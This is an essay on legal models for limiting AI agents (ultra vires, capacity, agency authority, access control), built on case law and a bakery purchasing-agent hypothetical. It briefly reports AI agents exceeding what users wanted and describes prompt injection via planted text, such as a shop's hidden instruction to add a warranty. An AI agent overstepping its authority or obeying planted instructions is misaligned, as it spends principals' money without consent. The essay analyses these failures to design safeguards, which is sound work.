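# Limiting what AI agents may do: ultra vires, limited capacity and agency-law authority as models

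## Four kinds of limit: capacity, authority, permission and technical ability

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot asked for a recipe returns text, but an AI agent might also fill a basket at an online grocer and pay for it. *Governing AI Agents* (2026), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, starts with an early example, Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights through a web browser. Such agents sometimes do more than their users wanted. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl 2026) collects some early cases: a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and an agent running a small experimental shop at the AI company Anthropic sold goods at a loss and hoarded tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks.

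The law has long had several ways of dealing with actors whose powers are limited. A company's founding documents may restrict what it can do, and an act outside those powers is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). Minors have limited capacity to make contracts. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, depends on authority, meaning how much power one person gave another or appeared to outsiders to have given. Each is a possible model for limiting AI agents.

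Any delegated act involves three parties. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf someone acts; for an AI agent, that is usually the user or the business that deploys it. The agent acts for the principal. The third party is whoever the agent deals with, such as a seller, a bank or another AI agent. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly than engineers do. A legal agent is a person who, by consent, acts under someone else's control and can change that party's legal relations. On the prevailing view, software cannot be a legal agent.

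Limits cause disputes largely because the third party often cannot see them. A supplier sees the order but not the instructions the principal gave the agent. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), the extent of a human agent's authority to deal for a company often depends on facts the other side cannot observe, such as what the board approved or what someone told the agent in private.

### Telling the four apart

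Capacity is a legal person's power to do something in law at all, such as make a binding contract. A sixteen-year-old can sign a contract to buy a guitar on instalments and take it home, but in most common-law countries she can usually cancel the contract afterwards because she lacked the full legal power to bind herself.

Authority is what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. Its core is actual authority, which lets the agent do what it reasonably understands the principal to want, based on what the principal has conveyed to it. The standard American formulation is section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law. The section, which Open Casebook reprints, also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A baker who sends an assistant to order flour has probably authorised the delivery charge too.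 When an instruction is unclear but the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, in context. Authority can therefore be wider or narrower than the literal text of an instruction.

A person with limited capacity to make their own contracts can still have authority to make contracts for someone else. A sixteen-year-old who can back out of buying a guitar can sell guitars as a shop employee, because those contracts bind the shop and depend on the shop's capacity. Section 3.05, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, provides that "any person" can ordinarily receive power to affect another's legal relations. The actor's own capacity matters only for the duties and liabilities the actor takes on personally. Montana Code Annotated's *Who may appoint an agent, who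 may be an agent* (2025) provides that a minor may not appoint an agent, but any person may be one.

A clerk may hold the key to a safe without being allowed to open it. The clerk is an adult with full legal capacity and is able to turn the key, but lacks the authority to do so. The same situation arises very often with computers, because a login works much like a key. Permission, in the computing sense, is what someone has configured a system to let a user or program do, and it can be much wider than authority.

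Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer to run a licence-plate search for money. His login let him run the search, but his department's policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the federal computer-crime statute, though the majority had no doubt that he had violated the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's note of the same title (2021), a person who may obtain information only for certain purposes does not violate that statute by obtaining it for another. Van Buren had permission but no authority, and under this statute the permission decided the matter. Other laws and an employer's own rules may still attach consequences to the lack of authority.

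Technical ability is what an agent can actually do, including in ways that nobody set up. Suppose a company gives its AI agent no access to the bank account, but the agent can read a shared folder where the owner saved the password. The agent could then make a payment without permission. An agent may also have permission but lack the ability, for example when a system permits it to order from a supplier whose checkout page it cannot use.

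In practice, the widest gap is often between authority and permission. Wei and Xiong (2026) describe how it arises in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. A user wants an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Every check succeeds, but nothing enforces the original restriction to one summary and one recipient. They write that "permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." They propose that systems grant authority as a set of permitted effects (which data the agent may read or disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend). Their paper specifies such a system but does not measure one in operation.

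### Frankel's point

It is hard to give someone exactly as much power as a task needs, as Tamar Frankel explains in *fiduciary duties*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law*. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors, are people whom others trust with power over their property or affairs. They need that power to do their work, but they can also use it to serve themselves or someone else. How much more power they hold than the task needs depends partly on how well anyone can describe the job in advance. An escrow agent, who keeps money safe until a deal completes, can work from a short list of instructions. An investment manager's instructions have to stay general because the right action depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Frankel also points out that nobody will entrust $100 for an expected gain of $5 when a 50% risk of embezzlement makes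 the expected loss $50.

Kolt applies the point to AI agents, quoting an earlier formulation by Frankel that the purpose for which a fiduciary may use his power is "narrower than the purposes for which he is capable of using that power". Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell, to whom, or how it may advertise. The access an agent needs to attempt this task would also let it do many things the user would never have approved.

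The comparison is imperfect because Frankel worries mainly about disloyalty, and an AI agent that orders flour has no obvious use for the money. The agent is more likely to misread its instructions or be steered by an outsider. Wei and Xiong give the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob", which an agent may treat as an order from its user. Engineers call planting such text prompt injection. But Frankel's point is about the size of the power, and it holds whatever the reason for the misuse. If anything, it applies more strongly to an agent that strangers can redirect.

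### A bakery and its purchasing agent

Suppose a bakery, run as a company, gives an AI purchasing agent a login to its suppliers' websites and tells it to buy ingredients, spending up to £2,000 an order on at most 30 days' credit. The agent then oversteps in four ways.

| What the agent orders | Within £2,000 an order? | An ingredient? | Within 30 days' credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 of flour | No | Yes | Yes |
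| A £1,500 mixer | Yes | No | Yes |
| £1,900 of flour on 90 days' credit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five £1,800 flour orders in one day | Yes, each of them | Yes | Yes |

All of these orders were within the bakery's capacity. An ordinary bakery company can own a mixer, spend £3,000 and take three months to pay, and its owner could have placed every order in person. The agent also had the technical ability to place the orders, since they went out. Whether it exceeded its permissions depends on how someone configured the software. If the login has no limits of its own, the agent had permission to place every order. If the bakery had set a £2,000 ceiling in the software, the £3,000 order would also have exceeded the agent's permissions, and the software would have blocked it.

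The remaining limit is authority. The £3,000 flour order, the mixer and the 90-day credit each contradict an express term. The five flour orders, which total £9,000, are harder to judge because they don't. The argument that they exceed the agent's authority has to be that anyone who knew how much flour a small bakery uses would reasonably understand that the owner did not want this much. If the bakery had a large new wholesale contract to fill, the same five orders might be good business.

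Of these, the £3,000 order is the easiest for a computer to catch, because the software only has to compare two numbers. *How to Count AIs* proposes a registry that would record limits of this sort for each AI agent, for example one class of asset but not another, obligations up to $10,000, one market, or an end date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit. The 90-day credit is nearly as easy to catch if the software receives the payment period as a number. If the period is in the supplier's standard terms, a person or a program has to read those first.

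A price check would not stop the mixer. The software has to check what the order is for, because a login to a wholesaler that sells both flour and machinery lets the agent buy either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that specify the allowable operations as well as the tool or dataset, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. The bakery could similarly list the product codes that the agent may order. The list would block the mixer, but it would also block a new yeast that nobody had added, and someone would have to decide whether baking paper is an ingredient.

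To catch the five flour orders, the software must keep a record of earlier orders, because a check that looks at one order at a time will approve all five. Wei and Xiong describe the same problem with several agents working on one task, where two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes mechanisms that track past actions and shared limits. Even with a record, the check can fail if orders arrive together. Suppose the bakery adds a ceiling of £4,000 a day and the agent submits all five orders at the same instant. If each check looks up the day's spending before any order is recorded, each finds £0, and £9,000 goes out. The remedy is to check the budget and reserve the order's share of it in one indivisible step. Two orders then take £3,600, and the third fails because it would bring the total to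 £5,400.

But somebody had to choose the £4,000 daily ceiling. A computer can enforce it, but cannot work out from "up to £2,000 an order" alone that five orders are absurd. A program with access to stock levels and past sales might flag them as odd, and another AI model might rate them unreasonable. Unlike comparing two numbers, that would involve a judgement about what the owner wanted, which could be wrong.

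### Two ways to borrow a doctrine

There are two ways to use old law for the bakery's problem. A court or legislature can apply a doctrine as law to settle who owes what once the £3,000 of flour has been delivered. Or a programmer, company or lawmaker can copy the doctrine's design, which lawyers worked out for people, into software or a new rule.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) discusses amending the law to impose obligations on AI systems, which may require treating them as legal actors. It also suggests using legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for AI design. One example is agency law, which limits what agents may do, sometimes requires them to consult the principal, and regulates when they may delegate work to a sub-agent.

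Kolt, writing alone, uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and sets aside its legal application to AI agents. Desai and Riedl argue that applying it directly is the wrong approach. They see little sense in managing software through incentives and penalties as if it were an employee, so they treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for engineering that meets it. Their answer relies partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another.

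Copying the design of a legal doctrine can be useful where the doctrine itself does not apply. In agency law, a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The bakery could imitate this by programming its system to hold any order above £2,000 until the owner approves it. This requires neither a court nor a theory of whether software can be a legal agent. But the hold works only while the order is still inside the bakery's system. Once the order has reached the supplier, a second business has a stake in it, and that business never agreed to the bakery's software settings.

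*Delegation Rights* (2026) makes a similar distinction about OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. OAuth shows that delegation can be narrow and revocable, but it does not settle whether a website must admit a user's AI agent when the owner objects.

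## Why an AI agent's acts are usually treated as its user's own

When the bakery's agent orders £3,000 of flour against a limit of £2,000, the law usually starts by treating the order as the bakery's own. Software is a tool, and a business is responsible for what it does with its tools. The American Law Institute took this view in 2006, in comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under the comment, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because both must be persons, able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Programs are instead instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

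### Contracts that nobody reviewed

A contract normally needs two parties who intend to make one, and nobody at the bakery intended this purchase. American law addresses this problem through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", which section 2(6) defines as programs or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents had done or what terms they had agreed on. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so on this view the bakery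 formed its intention when it switched the agent on.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as a purchase order, to a person "if it was the act of the person", and under the comment, an electronic agent's acts count as its user's. The comment gives three examples of a purchase order that carries a person's name: the person types the name, an employee types it "pursuant to authority", or a computer programmed to restock within particular parameters sends the order.

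Only the employee example mentions authority. The computer has only the parameters of its program, and in 1999 a program that worked properly could not go outside them. If the bakery set no ceiling on the login, its agent's order broke the instruction but stayed within every limit the software enforced. A court could read "parameters" as including the instruction, which would bring something like authority into the Act, but the text doesn't require that reading. The commissioners foresaw the difficulty. They wrote that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts might then interpret "electronic agent" to recognise the new abilities, but they didn't say how.

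Once an order is attributed to someone under section 9 of the Act, its effect depends on the context, the parties' agreement and ordinary contract law. Section 10 has separate rules for some errors.

In July 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as AI agents do. Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something was, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an act by the system belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The guide suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings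 and who benefited.

Agency law still applies alongside article 7. If a human buyer at the bakery runs the AI agent, the order is the buyer's act under article 7, and agency law then decides whether that act binds the bakery. Authority matters only between the buyer and the bakery, not between the buyer and the software.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a limited exception for the user. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the agent orders £300,000 of flour from a mill that has sold the bakery £1,500 a week for years, the mill should realise that something has gone wrong, and article 8 would probably stop it from enforcing the order. But an order for £3,000 looks ordinary. The bakery would have to pay for it, even though it had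 expressly forbidden the purchase, because the mill could not see the limit. The exception may narrow as people learn how often AI agents misread instructions, because a user can reasonably expect a well-known kind of mistake.

The commission made article 8 optional because some participants thought it unnecessary and feared that it would interfere with national contract law. It also considered a general rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges, who will need an answer if the mill also uses an AI agent and no human there has seen the order. Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for such dealings, though the European Law Institute (ELI)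 has not yet approved them.

### An insurer and its computer

Courts held businesses to their computers' output long before AI agents existed. An early example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had lost his car insurance for non-payment in August 1969. At about 12.45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or what time he had received the payment. State Farm's computer, which had neither piece of information, automatically reinstated the policy from 12.01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. More than a month later State Farm told Bockhorst that his cover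 could have begun only at about 1 p.m. on 4 October, when the agent received the cheque.

State Farm argued that it had never chosen to cover the accident and that an unimaginative machine had unavoidably reinstated the policy. The court disagreed and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

The decision rests on narrower ground than that line. Several State Farm employees, including the claims superintendent, knew about the accident by 6 October, and the reinstatement went out on 10 October. An insurer that knows of a loss and reinstates the policy anyway gives up its right to refuse cover. Bockhorst had hidden nothing, and the court traced the computer's mistake to omissions by State Farm's staff. The case is therefore good authority that a company cannot blame its computer for human errors, but weaker authority where the user gave a clear instruction and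 the software ignored it. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions people supply, which is much truer of an insurer's records system in 1969 than of an AI agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent usually has a maker as well as a user, and it often works on a website that belongs to someone else. A rule that treats the agent as a tool therefore has to specify whose tool it is. On 4 August 2026, a US appeals court considered this question for an AI agent for the first time.

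Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. A user might ask it to find a product on Amazon. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, running on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the Assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the computer-crime statute from Van Buren's case, and a similar California law.

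On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even where users have shared their login details with it. A customer's consent therefore could not replace Amazon's. Perplexity had to stop using AI agents in Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had collected, according to the copy of Jones Day's note on Mondaq. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

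The court then set the injunction aside. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had not communicated with Amazon's either, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. On that reasoning, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it made no difference under the statute whether Amazon had authorised it to. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an AI agent.

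The panel left much undecided. It said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and the result could be different for a system whose own servers contacted Amazon. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be enforced. Ropes & Gray note that the data company hiQ won a ruling in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn pages did not breach the same federal statute, but then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

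Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the August ruling depends on how those servers behaved, new facts about them could change the outcome.

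A customer can authorise the Assistant to buy a kettle, but cannot give Amazon's consent to its presence in the store. The August ruling removed one way for Amazon to enforce its refusal, but Amazon may still refuse. The ruling also shows that the tool rule can protect an AI agent's maker by placing responsibility on the user. Because the access was the user's act, the user has broken Amazon's terms if they forbid AI agents. Eric Goldman, on whose blog McCarthy's article appeared, asks where this leaves users, and whether a maker might become responsible if it gives them enough help. No court has yet identified how much help that would take.

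### Why every overstep falls on the user

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section creates no liability of its own, and a defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault. Similarly, under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot excuse itself merely because it used an automated system.

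Under a pure tool rule, no act can fall outside the agent's scope. If a human buyer with the same £2,000 limit had ordered £3,000 of flour, the bakery could argue that the buyer lacked authority. It might lose, for example because it had led the mill to believe the buyer had that authority, but the limit would be relevant. With an AI agent, the limit is only a fact about how the bakery set up its own equipment, so all four of the agent's oversteps count as the bakery's orders. The bakery is left with general contract law, such as the rules on mistake, and any claim it has against the software supplier.

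For a business this is often a fair result. The bakery chose the agent and could have put a £2,000 ceiling on the login, while the mill had no way to discover the limit. The rule also gives the bakery a reason to set the ceiling. It works less well for a consumer who cannot change the agent's settings, and worst when the other party caused the agent to overstep. If an online shop hides text on its page telling visiting AI agents to add an extended warranty, a rule that treats the agent purely as a tool means the customer bought the warranty. A court might release the customer under the law of fraud, but agency law is more direct, because a shop that planted the instruction cannot reasonably believe that the customer authorised the purchase.

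### The dispute over agency law

Agency law has a concept of scope, which the tool rule lacks. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement (Third) as its sole Reporter, advises caution about borrowing from agency law. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reports her view that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. DeMott warns that people who borrow selected pieces of agency law by analogy may keep its vocabulary but lose the detailed rules that give the words their meaning. She sees some use for apparent authority, but Mik has doubts about it. Mik argues that software does not qualify as a legal agent because it is not a person, cannot consent to the relationship and has no assets to pay for the losses it causes.

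Agency law cannot apply directly to AI agents because they are not legal persons. A court cannot hold software to legal duties unless a legislature first gives it legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies. But the bakery's approval hold on large orders works whether or not the software is a person. A legislature could also provide that a seller who knows an AI agent's spending limit may not enforce an order above it. That rule would govern the seller and the bakery, which are both already legal persons. Kolt's use of agency law as a framework for analysis does not require the software to be a person either.

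Consent matters because it subjects a legal agent to duties. A human buyer who takes the job agrees to follow instructions and put the bakery's interests first, and the bakery can dismiss or sue a buyer who doesn't. An AI agent makes no such agreement and faces no threat of a lawsuit, so an engineer who copies the duty of loyalty into software gets only a description of good behaviour and has to make up for what is missing with testing and tighter access. Limits on scope transfer to software much better, because the principal sets them alone and a £2,000 ceiling is the same whether or not the agent accepted it.

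The lack of assets is a more serious problem, even for someone who wants to copy only the design. When a human agent exceeds his authority and the principal doesn't have to pay, the seller can usually sue the agent for implying that he had authority. Suppose a legislature copied only the rule that protects principals, so that the bakery owed nothing on orders above its AI agent's limit. If the bakery had already baked the flour into bread, the mill might have some claim for the benefit the bakery had received. But the mill would have no agent to sue for its lost profit, because the software owns nothing. DeMott's warning about selective borrowing applies here. The legislature could close the gap by requiring insurance, or by letting a limit count only against sellers who were able to check it, but either would be new law that needs its own justification.

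Users of AI agents might not welcome agency law's rule that a principal generally counts as knowing what its agent knows, if the facts are material to the agent's duties. DeMott points out that a business could then have legal notice of all the material information its AI agent had processed, and perhaps of what the agent could have inferred. She suggests this might simplify litigation. Mik replies that the rule was made for human memory, and that what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract. The activity log is easier to search. If the bakery's agent opened an email recalling a batch of flour, the log may show it. State Farm lost partly because the Tenth Circuit similarly pooled its employees' knowledge. A lawmaker who borrowed agency law's limits on authority to protect users would have to decide whether to adopt this rule too.

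Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, objects that agency law fails where autonomy is greatest. His objection is strongest against actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable understanding. A court can ask a human buyer what he took "ingredients" to mean and compare his answer with what a sensible buyer would have thought. If an AI agent has planned a hundred steps by itself, there may be no instruction that bears on the disputed step, and no settled standard for what a reasonable program would have understood. A spending ceiling in the software avoids this problem because it blocks the £3,000 order however the agent arrived at it, and it becomes more useful as the agent's behaviour becomes harder to predict.

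## Ultra vires: limits on what an organisation can do at all

Under English company law, a contract outside the purposes in a company's founding document once had no legal effect, however sensible it was and whoever had agreed to it. The company lacked the legal capacity to make the contract, just as a small child lacks the capacity to make a will. The limit worked much like a spending ceiling in software. Legislators have since removed the rule from most dealings between companies and outsiders, but two recent proposals would revive parts of it for AI agents.

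### A carriage-maker buys a railway

Under the Companies Act 1862, the founders of a British company had to file a public document, the memorandum of association, whose objects clause set out what the company was for. The leading case on companies acting outside their objects is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). Ashbury's objects, which Justice Miller later quoted in the US Supreme Court case *Thomas v. Railroad Company*, allowed it to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and rolling stock, trade in timber, coal and metals, and carry on "the business of mechanical engineers and general contractors". The company bought a concession for a railway in Belgium, between Antwerp and Tournai, and hired a contractor, Hector Riche, to build the line. After paying out large sums, it repudiated the contract, and Riche sued.

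Riche won in the first court, and his victory stood when the judges in the next court divided equally. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the company. Riche had relied on the words "general contractors", but the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cairns, read them together with "mechanical engineers" to mean contracts connected with that trade. He observed that "general contractors", read alone, would have let a carriage-maker sell fire and marine insurance.

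The judges also disagreed about what followed if the railway was outside the company's objects. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn had reasoned that a corporation can make any contract unless the legislature takes that power away, and he found nothing in the 1862 Act that did so. Lord Cairns pointed out that the Act required a company to state its objects in its memorandum and did not let it change them afterwards. He concluded that Parliament meant the company to do nothing outside those objects, so the contract was void from the start. Programmers face the same choice when they configure an agent. They can allow every action they have not forbidden or, more strictly, allow only the actions on a list.

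The shareholders could not ratify the contract either, even by a unanimous vote. Ratification treats an act as if the principal had authorised it at the time, so it works only where the principal could have authorised it then. Ashbury's shareholders could not have authorised a Belgian railway, because that would have changed the company's objects. Parliament first let companies alter their objects in 1890, and then only with a court's approval. The bakery's approval hold is much less strict, since the owner can review a £3,000 order and release it. A limit modelled on *Ashbury* would stop the owner, as well as the agent, from buying £3,000 of flour.

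American courts applied a similar rule. In *Thomas*, a New Jersey railway company leased its whole line to three men for twenty years from August 1863, in return for half the takings. The company could end the lease early if it compensated them. It took the line back in 1868, after collecting its share for nearly five years, and arbitrators valued the men's loss at $159,437.07. A New Jersey court set the award aside. The US Supreme Court then held that the company had never had the power to grant the lease, so its promise of compensation was also void.

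Pullman used the same defence in the US Supreme Court's *Central Transp Co v. Pullman Palace Car Co* (1891). It had leased 119 sleeping cars, along with patents and railway contracts, for 99 years at $264,000 a year. After sixteen years it tried to hand everything back. The owner sued for $198,000 in rent, and Pullman replied that the owner had lacked the power to lease out its business. The Court agreed, so the owner could not collect the rent, and its investors lost income under a rule meant to protect them. A passage from the judgment on OpenJurist leaves open the possibility that a party could recover property handed over under an unlawful contract, or compensation for it.

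### How drafters escaped

Businesses responded by writing longer objects clauses. The company in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) was a rubber and tobacco planter whose memorandum ran to about thirty paragraphs and covered almost every kind of business. The closing sentence made each paragraph an independent object, so that judges could not treat the others as merely supporting the rubber business. The House of Lords accepted that the company could underwrite an oil company's shares, which meant promising to take any that other investors did not buy. Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters now used the memorandum to "bury beneath a mass of words" what a company really did, but the judges had to apply the document because the registrar had accepted it.

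*Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) went further still. A housebuilder had introduced another company to a source of finance and claimed a £20,000 fee. The other company refused to pay, arguing that arranging finance was outside the housebuilder's objects. But those objects included any business the directors thought the company could usefully carry on alongside its main one. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring the deal within the objects.

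After that, a well-drafted objects clause hardly limited anything, because the people it was supposed to restrain decided what it allowed. A permission that lets an AI agent use "any tool it considers helpful" has the same defect.

### Lack of power and misuse of power

By the 1980s judges were using "ultra vires" both when a company had no power to make a contract and when its directors had used a power it did have for an improper purpose. The Court of Appeal separated the two problems in *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel Corporation* (1986). Rolled Steel's memorandum let it guarantee other people's debts. Its controlling shareholder, who was also a director, had it guarantee what another of his companies owed to a steel supplier, a debt for which he was already personally liable. The guarantee did not benefit Rolled Steel, and the supplier knew that.

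The trial judge had called the guarantee ultra vires. The appeal court held that it was within the company's capacity, because the memorandum allowed guarantees and the directors' motives could not change that. The directors had nevertheless exceeded their authority by using the power for someone else's benefit. The supplier could not enforce the guarantee because it knew this, although a supplier who didn't know could have.

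If a company lacks a power altogether, an outsider who dealt with it innocently is not protected. If directors misused a power the company does have, the result depends on what the outsider knew, and the shareholders of a solvent company can usually approve the act if they all agree. As an example of a capacity rule that survives, Bensafi, Gomez and Greco cite a 2014 ruling by France's Cour de cassation that a company could not guarantee a shareholder's obligations if doing so might endanger the company's existence.

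When an AI agent does something wrong, it is usually misusing a power it has, as the bakery agent did in all four of its oversteps. A court applying *Rolled Steel* to the £3,000 order would therefore ask what the mill knew about the limit, whereas under *Ashbury* the mill's knowledge would be irrelevant.

### What legislators kept

Parliament cut back the strict rule in 1972 and again in 1989, and the Companies Act 2006 removed most of the rest. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles, the main internal rules in its constitution, specifically restrict them. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution deprived it of capacity. Section 40 protects a person who deals with the company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any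 limit in the constitution. That person need not enquire about such limits, and the law presumes good faith. Knowing that an act exceeds the directors' powers is not by itself bad faith.

The limit still applies inside the company. Suppose the bakery's articles confine it to baking and its directors sign a contract to buy a nightclub. The seller can normally enforce the contract. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the purchase, but only before the company is legally bound. The directors have broken their duty to follow the constitution and may have to compensate the company. Outsiders get narrower protection when they deal with charities.

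Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, reached a similar position in section 124 of its General Corporation Law. A lack of capacity or power no longer invalidates a corporation's act, but three kinds of claimant can still rely on that lack. A stockholder can sue to stop an unauthorised act. If a contract already exists, the court may set it aside if that is fair and every party to the contract is part of the lawsuit. The court may then compensate the parties for their losses, but not for expected profits. The corporation can also sue the directors or officers responsible, and the state's Attorney General can seek to dissolve the corporation or stop it carrying on unauthorised business.

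These statutes deal with limits on the company and, in section 40, on its directors. A £2,000 limit for one employee or AI agent is rarely in the company's constitution, so its effect on the mill depends on other rules.

### Hammersmith's swaps

The strict rule still applies to many public bodies, whose powers come from statute and whose money comes from taxpayers. *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1992) shows how much the rule can cost those who deal with them. In an interest-rate swap, two parties pay each other interest on an imaginary loan, one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that follows the market. A council that receives a fixed 10% on a notional £10 million and pays the market rate gains £200,000 a year if the market rate is 8%, but loses £400,000 if it is 14%. Between 1983 and 1989, Hammersmith made nearly 600 swaps and related deals with a notional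 value of about £6 billion, while its real debts were about £390 million. Interest rates rose sharply in 1988 and 1989, and the council faced heavy losses.

The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the deals unlawful. Councils had a statutory power to do things incidental to their functions, which included borrowing. The Court of Appeal thought this power covered some swaps, such as those that reduced the risk on actual debts. In January 1991 the House of Lords held that councils had no power to make any swaps.

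The ruling also voided the swaps made by more than a hundred other councils. The banks lost an estimated £600 million in total. They recovered some of it through claims for restitution, which returns what one party has paid under a void contract. The German bank Westdeutsche Landesbank had paid Islington council £2.5 million at the start of a ten-year swap, and Islington had paid back about £1.35 million before it stopped. The courts ordered Islington to repay the remaining sum of roughly £1.15 million. In 1996 the House of Lords allowed the bank only simple interest on that sum, not the compound interest it had asked for. The bank did not recover the profit it had expected from the swap.

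Lenders and contractors became wary of councils, and Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997. A council can certify that it has the power to make certain long contracts for services, and the contract then takes effect as if it did. A court can still strike the contract down on judicial review or an audit challenge, but the supplier can then claim whatever compensation the parties agreed for that event. The certificate moves most of the risk from the supplier to the council, which is better placed to know its own powers.

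### Which premise failed

*Ashbury* was hard on Riche, but the rule had a respectable argument behind it. A company's limits were on a public register, so anyone dealing with the company could read them and stay within them. Investors had put money into a carriage-maker, and treating contracts outside the company's limits as void kept that money out of foreign railways. If all of this was true, the rule protected owners and existing creditors while placing little burden on careful outsiders.

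The limits were public, at least until drafters filled them with thirty paragraphs of possible businesses, but the law wrongly assumed that outsiders could use them. In *Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd* (1953), a company formed to make gowns had switched to veneered panels. It ordered coke from a fuel merchant on notepaper that described it as a panel manufacturer. Under the doctrine of constructive notice, the law treated the merchant as knowing the objects clause, so he should have realised that the coke was for an unauthorised business. When the company became insolvent, he could not claim the price. Coke merchants don't read a customer's constitution before each delivery, and doing so would make no economic sense.

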